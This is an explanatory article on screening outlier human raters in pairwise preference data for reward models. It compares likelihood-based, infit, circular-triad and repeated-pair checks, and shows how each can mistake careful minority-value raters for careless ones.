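# Outlier screening in pairwise preference data for reward models: separating rater error from minority values

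## Pairwise preferences and the two sources of disagreement

Outlier screening in preference data means finding human judgments that look unreliable and limiting their influence on how an AI model is trained. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or judge) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which produces a preference label. A developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then uses the scores to guide the training of a language model.

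Raters often disagree for two reasons that call for opposite treatment. A careless rater chooses without regard to what the responses contain, while a minority rater judges carefully but by values or tastes that most raters do not share. Both produce unusual labels, so outlier screening can flag either. The developer can then drop the flagged label, downweight it, or flip it to the opposite choice. Any of these may improve the data if the rater was careless. If the label reflects a sincere preference, dropping or downweighting it reduces that preference's influence on the reward model, and flipping it trains the model on the opposite preference.

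### From a pair of responses to a score

The rating task varies mainly in the answers it allows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. Contractors could prefer either clip, call them equally good or decline to compare them, and took three to five seconds on average. The researchers counted an "equal" answer as half a preference for each clip and dropped the pairs that contractors declined to compare. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes a slower task for text, used to evaluate models rather than train them. Raters scored each response from 1 to 5, could mark common faults, and then chose among five options, ranging from one response being "much better", through a tie, to the other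 being "much better". About 65 raters covered 800 samples, or roughly a dozen each if every sample went to one person.

For training, developers usually reduce each judgment to a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To get scores from these they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of X − score of Y)))

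Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.39 gives the higher-scored response an 80% chance, and a gap of 4.6 gives it a 99% chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

Training works through the margin, which is the score of the response a rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The margin is negative when the rater went against the current scores. Each label adds this amount to the total loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

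loss for one label = log(1 + exp(−margin))

A label with a margin of 1.39 adds 0.22 to the total, and a label with a margin of −1.39 adds 1.61. If 80% of the labels favour X over Y, the total is smallest when the gap between their scores is 1.39, where the model predicts exactly 80%. The total does not depend on who gave which label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that the standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth. The result is a single set of scores for everybody.

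Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from the 1920s, sets out the original psychometric model. Each item makes an impression whose strength varies between occasions according to a normal curve, and a person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

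A shared scale leaves out differences between people's preferences. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) fits Thurstone's model to the choices of 303 Viennese economics students who compared universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. The fitted scale gives London a 66% chance of winning that comparison. This describes the group accurately, but it would be strange to call the 91 students who chose Paris mistaken, or to suppose that each student would pick London two times in three.

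### Two populations, one dataset

Suppose that each pair in a dataset has one label, that nobody recorded who gave it, and that the favoured response wins 80% of the time. At least two populations fit these data. In the first, each person picks the favoured response on 80% of occasions. In the second, 80% of people always pick the favoured response and 20% always pick the other one. A randomly chosen person from either population, asked once, has a 0.8 chance of picking the favoured response, so asking more people once each would not help to tell the populations apart.

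In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general result. They code the two choices as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement as the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice on a pair. It is 0 in the wavering population, where every rater has the same average of 0.6, and 0.64 in the split population. Anonymous single labels determine only the overall average, so any value from 0 to 0.64 is consistent with the same 80%. Hidden ties add more possible explanations. If 60% of answers reflect a real preference for the favoured response and the other 40% come from raters who see no difference but must choose, and so pick at random, the total is again 80%. When two populations produce the same percentage, any test that uses only these labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

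Binary labels alone leave the size of a preference ambiguous, as they do its source. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that they identify a gap in scores only relative to the amount of noise in the choices. Doubling both the gap and the noise leaves the percentage of choices for each response unchanged. A small difference in quality judged by steady raters can therefore look the same as a large one judged by erratic raters.

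*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the most extreme case, a hypothetical population in which half the people have preferences exactly opposite to those of the other half. Each response in every pair is then preferred 50% of the time, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent or chose at random.

A poor fit to a single Bradley-Terry model does not reveal whether raters have different preferences or some are careless. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that raters who each follow a Bradley-Terry model need not follow one as a group. Careless labels can also cause a misfit. Suppose X beats Y 80% of the time, Y beats Z 80% of the time, and X beats Z 94% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a fifth of the labels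 are replaced with coin flips, the first two figures drop to 74%. The model would then predict 89% for X against Z, but the true figure is 85%.

A century ago, Thurstone derived his equation for one observer who judges the same pair many times, then extended it to a group in which each person judges once. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against some feature of the items. Much preference data for language models comes from groups that are split in this way.

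### Data that could separate them

The most direct remedy is to show the same rater the same pair again. Two different raters contradict each other 32% of the time in both populations, but a rater contradicts their own first answer 32% of the time in the wavering population and never in the split population. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates is always half the persistent disagreement, so repeats can be used to measure it when single labels can't. Their result assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are. Estimating persistent disagreement for each pair also takes a lot of data. In their simulation, Saravanan and colleagues gave each pair 512 single labels and up to 64 repeats.

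Rater identities help even if no rater labels the same pair twice. If the same fifth of raters dissents on every pair, then after 20 labels each, those raters have dissented 20 times and the rest never. If every rater instead dissents at random a fifth of the time, most counts are near four. Halpern and colleagues report that, in theory, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types in a population, under mild structural conditions. Learning a particular rater's tastes is much harder because the number of varied comparisons that rater must supply grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, as Chidambaram and colleagues point out.

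Labels from five anonymous raters give a better estimate of the percentage who prefer a given response than one label does. But that percentage can be the same whether individual people waver or the population is split between stable, opposing preferences. The extra labels do show which pairs raters disagree on. Random choices by a few careless raters should spread disagreement across all the pairs they saw, while a conflict of values should concentrate it on certain subjects. If the raters are identified, several labels per pair also show whether the same people consistently take the same side.

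Facts about raters, such as where they live or what they believe, offer indirect evidence of whether a disagreement reflects error or values. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, expect disagreement over what counts as religious speech to follow geography and demographics. Disagreement that follows such lines is hard to explain by inattention alone. The kind of question also matters. Kraus and Kroll place rating tasks on a scale from counting the words in a document, where a dissenting answer is wrong, to identifying sexist language, where raters must draw on their own beliefs. Most comparisons of AI responses involve both kinds of judgment, because a response can contain a false date and also have an irritating tone.

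Chidambaram and colleagues propose instead asking each rater to choose the best of three responses. They show that one such choice per rater identifies the distribution of tastes, given unlimited raters, enough variety in the responses, and a simple class of reward functions. Their experiment, which used three synthetic personalities (two of them exact opposites) and one choice per simulated rater, gave less encouraging results. On the two opposed personalities, a method that sorts raters into types reached accuracies of 52% and 55% with choices between two options, and 58% on both with choices among three. Training on the true types gave 76% and 77%.

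Most of this information is missing in practice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that major public preference datasets have either one rater per pair or a single merged label, even though studies of two datasets with several labels per pair attribute most disagreement to causes other than error. Developers also share little about the raters.

### What carelessness does to the scores

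Pure carelessness is the milder problem. If the true preference for X over Y is 80% and a fifth of the labels are coin flips, X wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of the time, and the gap in scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Coin flips shrink a percentage's distance from 50% in proportion to their share of the labels, so they can erase a preference but never reverse it.

Random labels weaken strong preferences the most. If a fifth of labels are random, unanimous agreement appears as 90%, and a true 99% appears as 89%, which cuts the inferred gap in scores by more than half. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better option is, whereas under the plain Bradley-Terry model mistakes become vanishingly rare once the gap is wide.

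Halpern and colleagues show that in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a free score for every response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the rest of the pool. If random labels are spread evenly across all pairs, they pull each average towards 50% by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Random labels that are spread unevenly can change it. For example, if raters stop reading long answers and half of a long response's labels are random, a response that should win 90% of its comparisons wins only 70%, and a short response that wins 75% ranks above it.

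Systematic errors can reverse a preference. Xu and colleagues note that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive responses. Suppose that 60% of attentive raters prefer a cautious answer to a confident one, but a fifth of all raters pick whichever answer sounds more confident. The cautious answer then wins only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so the confident answer ranks first. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates both random and systematic errors. Its simulated raters may choose at random or flip a label by accident, which only weakens a preference, but they may also give too much weight to the end of a clip, which can reverse one.

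Good design removes some systematic errors. Command A's evaluators shuffled the order of the two responses, so a rater who always picks the one on the left is in effect choosing at random. Shuffling cannot do the same for preferences based on confidence or length, which are properties of the response itself. Repeated questions would not expose a rater who always picks the confident answer either, because that rater is consistent. Whether this is a bias or a taste is partly a matter of judgment, and Saravanan and colleagues note that persistent disagreement may reflect values or merely a different reading of the instructions.

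### Three raters

To compare screening rules on equal terms, suppose the shared scale gives the favoured response an 80% chance of being picked in every pair. Rater A follows the scale. Rater B is careless and picks at random. Rater C holds a minority view and reverses the scale on contested pairs, picking the favoured response only 20% of the time, but follows it on all other pairs. How often C picks the favoured response overall depends on the share of pairs that are contested.

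| Rater | Picks the favoured response on contested pairs | On other pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the scale | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B, flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C, all pairs contested | 20% | none | 20% |
| C, 30% of pairs contested | 20% | 80% | 62% |

C's choices are as consistent as A's on every pair, but when all pairs are contested, C matches the scale less often than B, the coin flipper. When 30% are contested, C's match rate falls between A's and B's, so C could be mistaken for a slightly less attentive version of A. At 50% contested, C would match the scale on 50% of pairs overall, the same as B.

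Removing raters like B also has a different effect from removing raters like C. If a fifth of the pool are like B and the rest are like A, the favoured response wins 74% of the time, and removing the careless fifth restores the 80% rate found among attentive raters. If that fifth are like C instead, the favoured response wins 68% of the time on contested pairs. Removing them also raises the rate to 80%, but that overstates how much careful raters agree, and the gap in scores on those pairs nearly doubles, from 0.75 to 1.39.

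Most screening rules are of two kinds. An agreement rule scores a rater or a label by how well it matches other people's choices, or a model trained on them. A self-consistency rule compares a rater's answers only with that rater's other answers. A rule of either kind should be judged by whether it works on reward-model data, which has many pairs but few labels per pair, and by how it affects C.

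## Comparing each rater with the other raters

Researchers in image quality and school assessment were deciding which raters to trust long before reward models existed. Two of their agreement rules both start by fitting a shared scale and measuring how surprising one person's choices are on it. The image-quality rule measures this with the log-likelihood of those choices, and the school-assessment rule uses a statistic called infit.

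### Leaving one observer out

In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) set out a rule for studies in which people compare images or videos. They worry about observers who misunderstand or ignore the instructions, because a few of them can push the scale towards a wrong solution.

They take one observer out of the data and fit a Thurstone scale to everyone else's choices. The scale gives a probability for each choice that the omitted observer made, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the observer's log-likelihood. The closer it is to zero, the better the observer agrees with the others. They repeat this for every observer and then convert each result into a score:

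outlier score = (first quartile − observer's log-likelihood) / interquartile range

The first quartile is the log-likelihood that a quarter of the observers fall below, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the log-likelihoods. The customary threshold for flagging an observer is a score of 1.5, from the statistician John Tukey's general rule for finding outliers. Only low likelihoods count, so the rule never flags an observer for agreeing too much. Leaving the observer out matters most in small studies, where one person's choices can move the scale enough to make those choices look ordinary.

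The outlier score depends heavily on how many choices each person makes. Suppose most raters are like A, who follows the shared scale, and the scale gives the favoured response an 80% chance of being picked in every pair. Picking the favoured response then has a log-likelihood of −0.22 and picking the other −1.61, so A averages −0.50 per choice. If everyone makes 56 choices, random variation alone gives an interquartile range of about 0.10 and a first quartile of −0.55. Rater B, who flips a coin, averages −0.92 and has an outlier score of 3.7. If everyone makes only 14 choices, the interquartile range doubles and B's score falls to 1.6, barely above the threshold for flagging.

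Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk tried the rule on a study in which 18 observers compared methods for adapting high-contrast video to ordinary screens. One observer scored 2.72. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk plotted how often this person had chosen each method, using the raw choices because scaling can hide a pattern peculiar to one observer. The person had a different opinion of three methods but otherwise chose much like the rest. The two researchers could not justify removing the answers, so they kept them. The person's pattern looks more like that of rater C, who reverses the scale on contested pairs and follows it elsewhere, than that of a coin flipper.

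In simulations, they also found that an outlier distorted the scale most when there were few valid observers, and was harder to detect when each observer repeated the comparisons only a few times. They therefore advise having every observer make each comparison at least three times. Here the repeats only make the comparison with other observers more precise, although repeats can also be used as a separate test. On real datasets, they found that the automatic criterion was not always accurate because the judgments were subjective. They recommend that the experimenter examine the answers of flagged observers and make the final decision.

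That last step is easy to lose when the rule is implemented in software. Mantiuk's documentation for *pwcmp*, the Matlab package that implements the method, now lists two observers above 1.5 in the same video example, and the sample code deletes both. The page still advises users to investigate anyone near or above 1.5, but a user who copies the code will skip the investigation.

A December 2024 revision to the software may explain why the scores changed. The software now divides each log-likelihood by the number of choices, so raters no longer score worse for making more of them. Under the old version, the careful rater A would have totalled −50 after 100 choices and the careless rater B −46 after 50, so A would have looked slightly worse than B.

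### Judge infit

Schools and exam boards use a method called comparative judgement, in which teachers or examiners see two pieces of pupils' work and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. No More Marking's *Judge Infit*, a guide from a company that runs such assessments, explains how to check each judge against the result. The fitted scores give a probability that the judge would pick a particular script. The residual is 1 minus that probability if the judge picked the script, and 0 minus it if not. Squaring the residual removes the sign. Infit compares the judge's squared residuals with what the model expects:

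infit = sum of squared residuals / sum of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability for each decision, and p × (1 − p) is the variance the model predicts. A judge who follows the scale has an infit near 1. Higher values mean more disagreement than the model predicts, and lower values mean more predictable choices. If p is 0.8, picking the favoured script adds 0.04 to the top of the fraction, and picking the other adds 0.64. Either choice adds 0.16 to the bottom. Infit is one of many possible checks on the model, and Wu, Niezink and Junker (2022) propose a framework of them in *A diagnostic framework for the Bradley–Terry model*.

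Unlike the image-quality rule, this calculation normally uses a scale fitted to all the judges, including the one being checked. In a small panel, a dissenting judge shifts the scale towards their own choices and so looks a little less unusual.

No More Marking uses its own data to set the infit above which a judge's decisions suggest inconsistency with other judges. For judges with 21 or more decisions, this threshold, which the company calls the 95% infit, is 1.74 in primary schools and 1.29 in secondary schools. For judges with 20 or fewer, it is 2.18 and 1.36. The primary tasks involve short texts and many judges, while the secondary tasks involve longer texts and fewer judges. An infit of 1.5 therefore suggests inconsistency in secondary schools but not in primary schools. In its national assessments, No More Marking excludes a judge from the moderation task if their infit is more than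 two standard deviations higher than that of the other judges on the local task.

The company also warns that a judge with a high infit may simply have a different view of good writing. RM Compare's *Judge Misfit*, the guide to a similar product, lists three explanations for a high value: the judge applied a different but coherent standard, misunderstood the task or drifted from it, or made too few decisions or saw too many close pairs. Infit alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Speed doesn't help much either, since RM Compare found that faster judges are not automatically more likely to misfit. It advises talking to flagged judges about their reasoning before considering exclusion.

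Researchers who use infit often keep the judges it flags. *Howzat?* (2024) compared hints written by people and by AI for novice programmers, with human judges choosing the better hint. The study kept the judges that infit flagged, on the grounds that infit measures whether judges agree with their peers and not whether they are consistent with themselves.

Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot, in *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, found some evidence of what the misfitting judges valued. They asked 37 people from an online work platform to compare essays by learners of English and say which writer was more advanced. Two judges had infit values more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a survey taken beforehand, both had rated organisation as slightly more important, and grammar as slightly less important, than the other judges had. The survey had already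 screened out people who failed attention checks, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the misfit. But the differences were small, there were only two misfitting judges, and each had made about ten comparisons, half the minimum that No More Marking recommends before relying on infit. Thwaites and colleagues kept both judges because they assumed that misfitting judges may contribute useful information.

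### How the example raters score

The table applies both rules to the three example raters. It assumes that each rater made 56 choices, that most raters in the pool are like A, and that the scale gives the favoured response an 80% chance of being chosen in every comparison.

| Rater | Mean log-likelihood per choice | Outlier score | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the scale | −0.50 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
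| B, flips a coin | −0.92 | 3.7 | 2.13 |
| C, all pairs contested | −1.33 | 7.8 | 3.25 |
| C, 30% of pairs contested | −0.75 | 2.0 | 1.68 |

Both rules rank the raters in the same order because, with a constant 80% prediction, each score depends only on how often a rater picks the favoured response. Once more than half the pairs are contested, C, the careful dissenter, scores worse than B, the coin flipper. A developer who removes the lowest-scoring raters first will then remove C before B.

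When 30% of pairs are contested, whether C is flagged depends on the threshold. C's outlier score of 2.0 is above the usual threshold of 1.5. C's infit of 1.68 is just under No More Marking's primary-school value and well over its secondary-school value. Lowering the threshold to catch more careless raters would also catch some attentive ones by chance. If rater A made 21 choices on these pairs, A's infit would exceed 1.29 about 23% of the time and 1.74 about 1% of the time. A threshold taken from one kind of task can therefore be badly wrong for another.

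C's infit also depends on how many people share C's view. If a fifth of the pool are like C and every pair is contested, the scale fitted to the whole pool gives the favoured response only a 68% chance of being chosen. C's infit then falls from 3.25 to 1.79, and A's falls to 0.80.

A flag at two standard deviations above the mean then misses C entirely. If a share f of judges all have the same high infit and everyone else has the same low one, the high group is √((1 − f) / f) standard deviations above the mean, however large the difference between the groups. That is 3 standard deviations when the group is a tenth of the judges and exactly 2 when it is a fifth. For the outlier score, the corresponding limit is a quarter of the pool. If the dissenting group is larger than that, the first quartile falls inside it and its members' scores drop to about zero.

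These limits are approximate because real scores vary by chance, but they mean that both rules are most likely to exclude people whose views are rare in the pool. If a developer recruits only one rater from a particular country, the rules may exclude that rater, though they probably wouldn't if a quarter of the pool came from there. Both rules also keep careless raters if there are enough of them.

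### What happens to the scale after removal

The clearest test of removing raters comes from England's exam regulator, Ofqual. *Improving awarding*, by Curcin, Howard and colleagues, describes pilots from 2018 and 2019 in which judges compared exam scripts from different years so the regulator could work out which marks represented the same standard. The researchers usually removed individual judgments with a standardised residual above 4, meaning the judge chose against a script that the model gave at least a 94% chance of winning. A few judges still had unusually high infit. The researchers reran the analyses without these judges, found "virtually no impact" on the estimated grade boundaries, and put them back.

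A few careless judges did little harm even when left in, which weakens the case for removing them. But most judges in this setting agreed (individual infit was mostly between 0.4 and 1.4), so we can't infer from removing a few misfits here what would happen in a pool with a large, organised disagreement.

Grade boundaries are only one outcome. Researchers also report scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real:

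reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that this reliability figure is a good proxy for agreement between raters. They recommend a minimum of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Reliability rises with the number of comparisons. Curcin and colleagues found values of 0.7 to 0.8 with about 10 comparisons per script, and above 0.9 with 20 or more. Dropping a judge removes comparisons and so lowers reliability, which has to be weighed against any gain in agreement.

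A rough calculation shows how much removing raters can increase reliability. Suppose each item appears in 20 comparisons, attentive raters typically prefer the better of two items 80% of the time, and a fifth of the comparisons come from raters whom the researcher then removes. Let the true variance be half the squared gap between typical items, and let the squared standard error be 1 divided by the sum of p × (1 − p) over an item's comparisons. Reliability then rises to about 0.71, from 0.68 if the removed raters were flipping coins or from 0.55 if they were dissenters like C on every pair.

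Removing the dissenters improves reliability about five times as much as removing raters who choose at random, even though the dissenters judged carefully. Their choices pull the scores of good and bad items together more strongly than random choices do, so removing them spreads the scores out more. A developer who chooses the screening rule that gives the highest reliability will therefore tend to favour rules that remove minority raters.

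High reliability doesn't show that raters share one standard. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, note that scale separation reliability may be too high when raters work from different underlying truths. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), by Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, describes a case from a school chemistry experiment in which students and teachers judged the same kind of work. Each group produced a reliable scale (0.893 for students, 0.874 for teachers), but the students prioritized recalling facts and the teachers prioritized scientific explanation. A single teacher in a pool of students could have a high infit, as could a single student in a pool of teachers.

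### Tasks with one agreed quality

In that chemistry example, the teachers' standard should fairly clearly take priority, as Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs accept. Agreement rules make most sense when, as here, the people running the exercise have decided in advance what they are measuring. If an exam is meant to measure understanding of chemistry, a judge who rewards neat handwriting is wrong for that purpose, however sincerely they prefer it. Consistency also matters to the pupils, whose results shouldn't depend on which judge saw their work.

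There is evidence that disagreement in such tasks can reflect a lack of competence. *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023), which defends the method in reply to Kelly and colleagues, describes studies in which research mathematicians judged mathematical work alongside postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since age 16. The non-experts' judgments were unreliable, and their scores correlated only modestly with the experts'. Students judging their peers' work were usually more reliable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. A judge who disagrees with a panel of mathematicians about a proof is probably mistaken.

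The defence depends on having the right panel, though. Agreement statistics can't establish that the mathematicians are right. If most judges in a pool were non-experts with a shared misconception, infit could flag the expert as the outlier. The case for trusting the mathematicians rests on their training and on comparisons with something outside the panel. Jones and Inglis say that researchers need to test validity, and report checking comparative judgement against standardised tests, marks and earlier grades.

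Kelly and colleagues also find a contradiction in how supporters of comparative judgement justify removing judges. Many supporters say that the method is valid because it combines experts' varied views. Yet they usually explain a judge's misfit as a different conception of quality, which is the kind of variety they said they wanted. Kelly and colleagues argue that discarding an expert's judgments is justified only if those judgments don't reflect the expert's knowledge, for example because the expert rushed to finish. A high infit does not establish that an expert's judgments have this problem.

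Preference data for language models mix questions of fact with questions of taste and value. An agreement rule is a reasonable way to look for errors of fact, at least when the majority is well informed. On questions of taste and value, there may be no agreed standard of quality that the majority could judge better than a dissenting rater. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which judges from Britain, Sweden and the United States valued different things in the same kind of design portfolio. A single infit value for each rater averages over both kinds of question.

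### Scoring a rater with a reward model

Neither rule applies directly to reward-model data. In the video study, many observers compared the same few methods, so the scale barely depended on any one observer. Kinnear and colleagues found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale, while Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41. Preference datasets usually have one rater per pair, so leaving that rater out removes all the direct evidence about the responses they judged and leaves no scale for scoring the rater.

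A reward model predicts scores from the text of a response, so it can score a rater's pairs even if no other rater labeled them. The developer trains the model on everyone else's labels, runs it on the omitted rater's pairs, and records the margin for each label. The developer then averages the log-likelihood of the rater's labels, which is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, and compares this average across raters. The model also gives a probability for each choice, from which the developer can calculate infit.

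Training one model per rater would take a lot of compute with hundreds of raters. The developer could instead split the raters at random into, say, ten groups, and score each group's labels with a model trained on the other nine. The split needs to be by rater rather than by label, because if some of a rater's labels stay in the training data, the model may learn that rater's habits and assign their other choices a higher probability.

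The main new problem is that raters see different prompts, some harder than others. Suppose one careful rater gets pairs in which 95% of people prefer the same response, and another gets near-ties that split 55% to 45%. Both follow the shared scale perfectly. The first averages −0.20 per choice and the second −0.69, which would count as a large difference in quality under the log-likelihood rule. A coin flipper averages −0.70 on the near-ties, so the rule can hardly distinguish a coin flipper from the second rater.

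Infit largely removes the unfairness to the careful rater, because it divides by the variance expected on each pair. Both careful raters have an infit of 1. But infit does not expose the coin flipper on near-ties, because near-ties contain almost no information about whether a rater is paying attention. That coin flipper has an infit of 1.02, while a coin flipper on the easy pairs would have an infit of 9.5.

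Even in school assessment, the correction seems incomplete. Curcin and colleagues found lower infit when scripts were paired at random than when judges compared scripts with similar marks, and suggest that judges agreed almost completely on the very unequal pairs. RM Compare also warns that many close pairs can inflate misfit.

Infit also depends on accurate probabilities, and a reward model's probabilities may be too extreme on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer one response but the model predicts 90%. A rater who prefers that response 70% of the time then has an infit of 2.78, higher than the coin flipper's 2.13 in the table. This could happen to a doctor who labels most of the medical prompts in a dataset. Once the developer leaves out the doctor's labels, the model has few medical examples to learn from, and its errors on those prompts would make the doctor look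 unreliable.

A shared bias towards long or confident answers causes a similar distortion, because the model learns the bias from the other raters' labels. A rater who checks the content and prefers a short, correct answer will have negative margins on those pairs and a poor score overall.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, has a problem similar to that of prompt difficulty. To prevent favouritism, one of its scoring methods excludes any AI judge from the same model family as the system under test. Each system's average then comes from a different set of judges, so it reflects their severity as well as the system's quality. One model rose from second place to first in English because the excluded judge was severe. The benchmark's preferred analysis keeps every judge and estimates system and judge effects together in a single model. In preference data, the rater is the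 one being scored, and the difficulty of the rater's prompts affects that score. A joint model could in principle separate the two, but it would need some overlap, with several raters judging the same pairs or at least closely similar ones.

Assigning prompts to raters at random is simpler. Over enough labels, everyone then gets about the same mix of easy and hard pairs, so differences in log-likelihood no longer come from some raters getting harder pairs. But this rules out sending medical prompts to doctors, and it doesn't help rater C, who still gets a fair share of the contested pairs and will keep disagreeing on them with a model trained on everyone else.

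## Checking a rater against repeated and known answers

Developers can check a rater in three ways without comparing the rater with others. They can count contradictions among the rater's choices, show the rater the same pair twice, or ask questions whose answers they already know.

### Counting circular triads

Suppose a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No ranking of the three fits these choices, which form a circular triad. In *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940), Kendall and Babington Smith turned the number of such triads into a score for a person who has judged every possible pair from a set of items:

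coefficient of consistence = 1 − circular triads / largest possible number of circular triads

*Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the R documentation for a function that computes the consistency score, gives the largest possible number of circular triads among n items as n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. A score of 1 means that one ranking explains every choice.

Seven items make 21 pairs and 35 triads. The three choices within a triad can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a coin flipper averages 35 / 4 = 8.75 circular triads. The maximum is 7 × 48 / 24 = 14, so the coin flipper's average consistency score is 1 − 8.75/14 = 0.375, well above zero. A coin flipper has three or fewer circular triads only about 3% of the time, so three is a reasonable cut-off for seven items.

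Reversing all of a rater's choices reverses each circular triad but leaves the number of triads unchanged, so the count doesn't penalize a consistent minority. Suppose seven responses are evenly spaced on the shared scale and each beats the next one down 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rater A, who follows the scale, averages 0.6 circular triads, and so does rater C, who reverses the whole ranking. On both infit and the leave-one-out likelihood, however, C would score worse than rater B, the coin flipper.

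The number of circular triads also depends on how closely matched the responses are. If each response beats the next only 55% of the time, A averages 7.7, almost as many as B.

Single slips also differ in how much they add to the count of circular triads. R Documentation reproduces an example from the 1940 paper, in which a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. The dog chose apple over meat, but it chose meat over the other four foods and those four over apple. Its choices contain five circular triads out of a possible eight, which is the average for coin flips. Four of the five depend on the choice of apple over meat, and without it the dog would look fairly consistent. A slip between two neighbours in the ranking may create no circular triads.

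### Intransitive choices made with care

A careful rater can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that such intransitive preferences can arise naturally when items differ in several ways and a different aspect decides each comparison.

For example, suppose a rater cares most about accuracy but goes by tone when the difference in accuracy is small. X is slightly more accurate than Y, and Y is slightly more accurate than Z, but Z has the best tone and X the worst. The rater picks Y over X and Z over Y because of tone. The accuracy gap between X and Z is too big to ignore, so the rater picks X over Z. These three choices form a circular triad, and the rater would make them again the next day.

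The classic evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which neighbouring ones differed only slightly in the chance of winning, so people were tempted to compare the prizes instead. For gambles further apart in the series, the difference in the chance of winning became hard to ignore. He reported that people's choices under these conditions could be intransitive in a consistent and predictable way.

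In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that there was no clear evidence of intransitive preferences. Part of their argument concerns people whose preferences vary from one moment to the next. For example, a person might rank three items X-Y-Z a third of the time, Y-Z-X a third of the time and Z-X-Y the rest. Each of these rankings is transitive, but over many trials the person chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues showed that a mixture of transitive rankings like this one can account for the data in many of the studies.

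If that person judged each pair once, at separate moments, a third of their triads would be circular, compared with a quarter for someone who answered by coin flip. A high count of circular triads is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, whichever side is right about Tversky's gambles.

Repeating the choices gives a better test. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2009) estimated the error rate for each choice from how often people reversed themselves when they saw it again. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the results were compatible with everyone having transitive preferences. Some researchers still dispute this because they find that models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time fit part of the data better.

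To screen a rater who produces a circular triad, the developer can show the same three pairs again. A rater who chooses at random will repeat all three choices only one time in eight, while a rater with a firm but intransitive rule will repeat them nearly every time.

### Showing the same pair twice

Repeated pairs are useful even without triads. On any pair, raters A and C each pick one of the responses 80% of the time, so each gives the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. B does so 50% of the time. A and C often pick opposite responses, but this doesn't affect how often each repeats their own answer.

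The gap between 68% and 50% is small enough that the developer needs a fair number of repeats. For a one-sided test that lets 5% of coin flippers through and recognises 80% of raters like A and C, the standard formula gives:

pairs needed = (1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.68 × 0.32))² / (0.68 − 0.50)² ≈ 46

A rater passes by giving the same answer as the first time on at least 29 of the 46 repeated pairs. About 19% of careful raters still fail, whatever their values. It takes about 78 repeated pairs to reduce both the share of careful raters who fail and the share of careless raters who pass to 5%.

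The test needs far fewer repeats when the pairs are clearer. If a careful rater picks the same response 95% of the time, about seven repeats are enough. If the rater picks it only 60% of the time, self-agreement is 52%, and the developer would need nearly 4,000. But a pair that is clear to most raters may be hard to decide for someone with different values, so choosing repeats by the size of the majority could put C at a disadvantage. It is safer to choose pairs on which the rater being tested expressed a strong preference.

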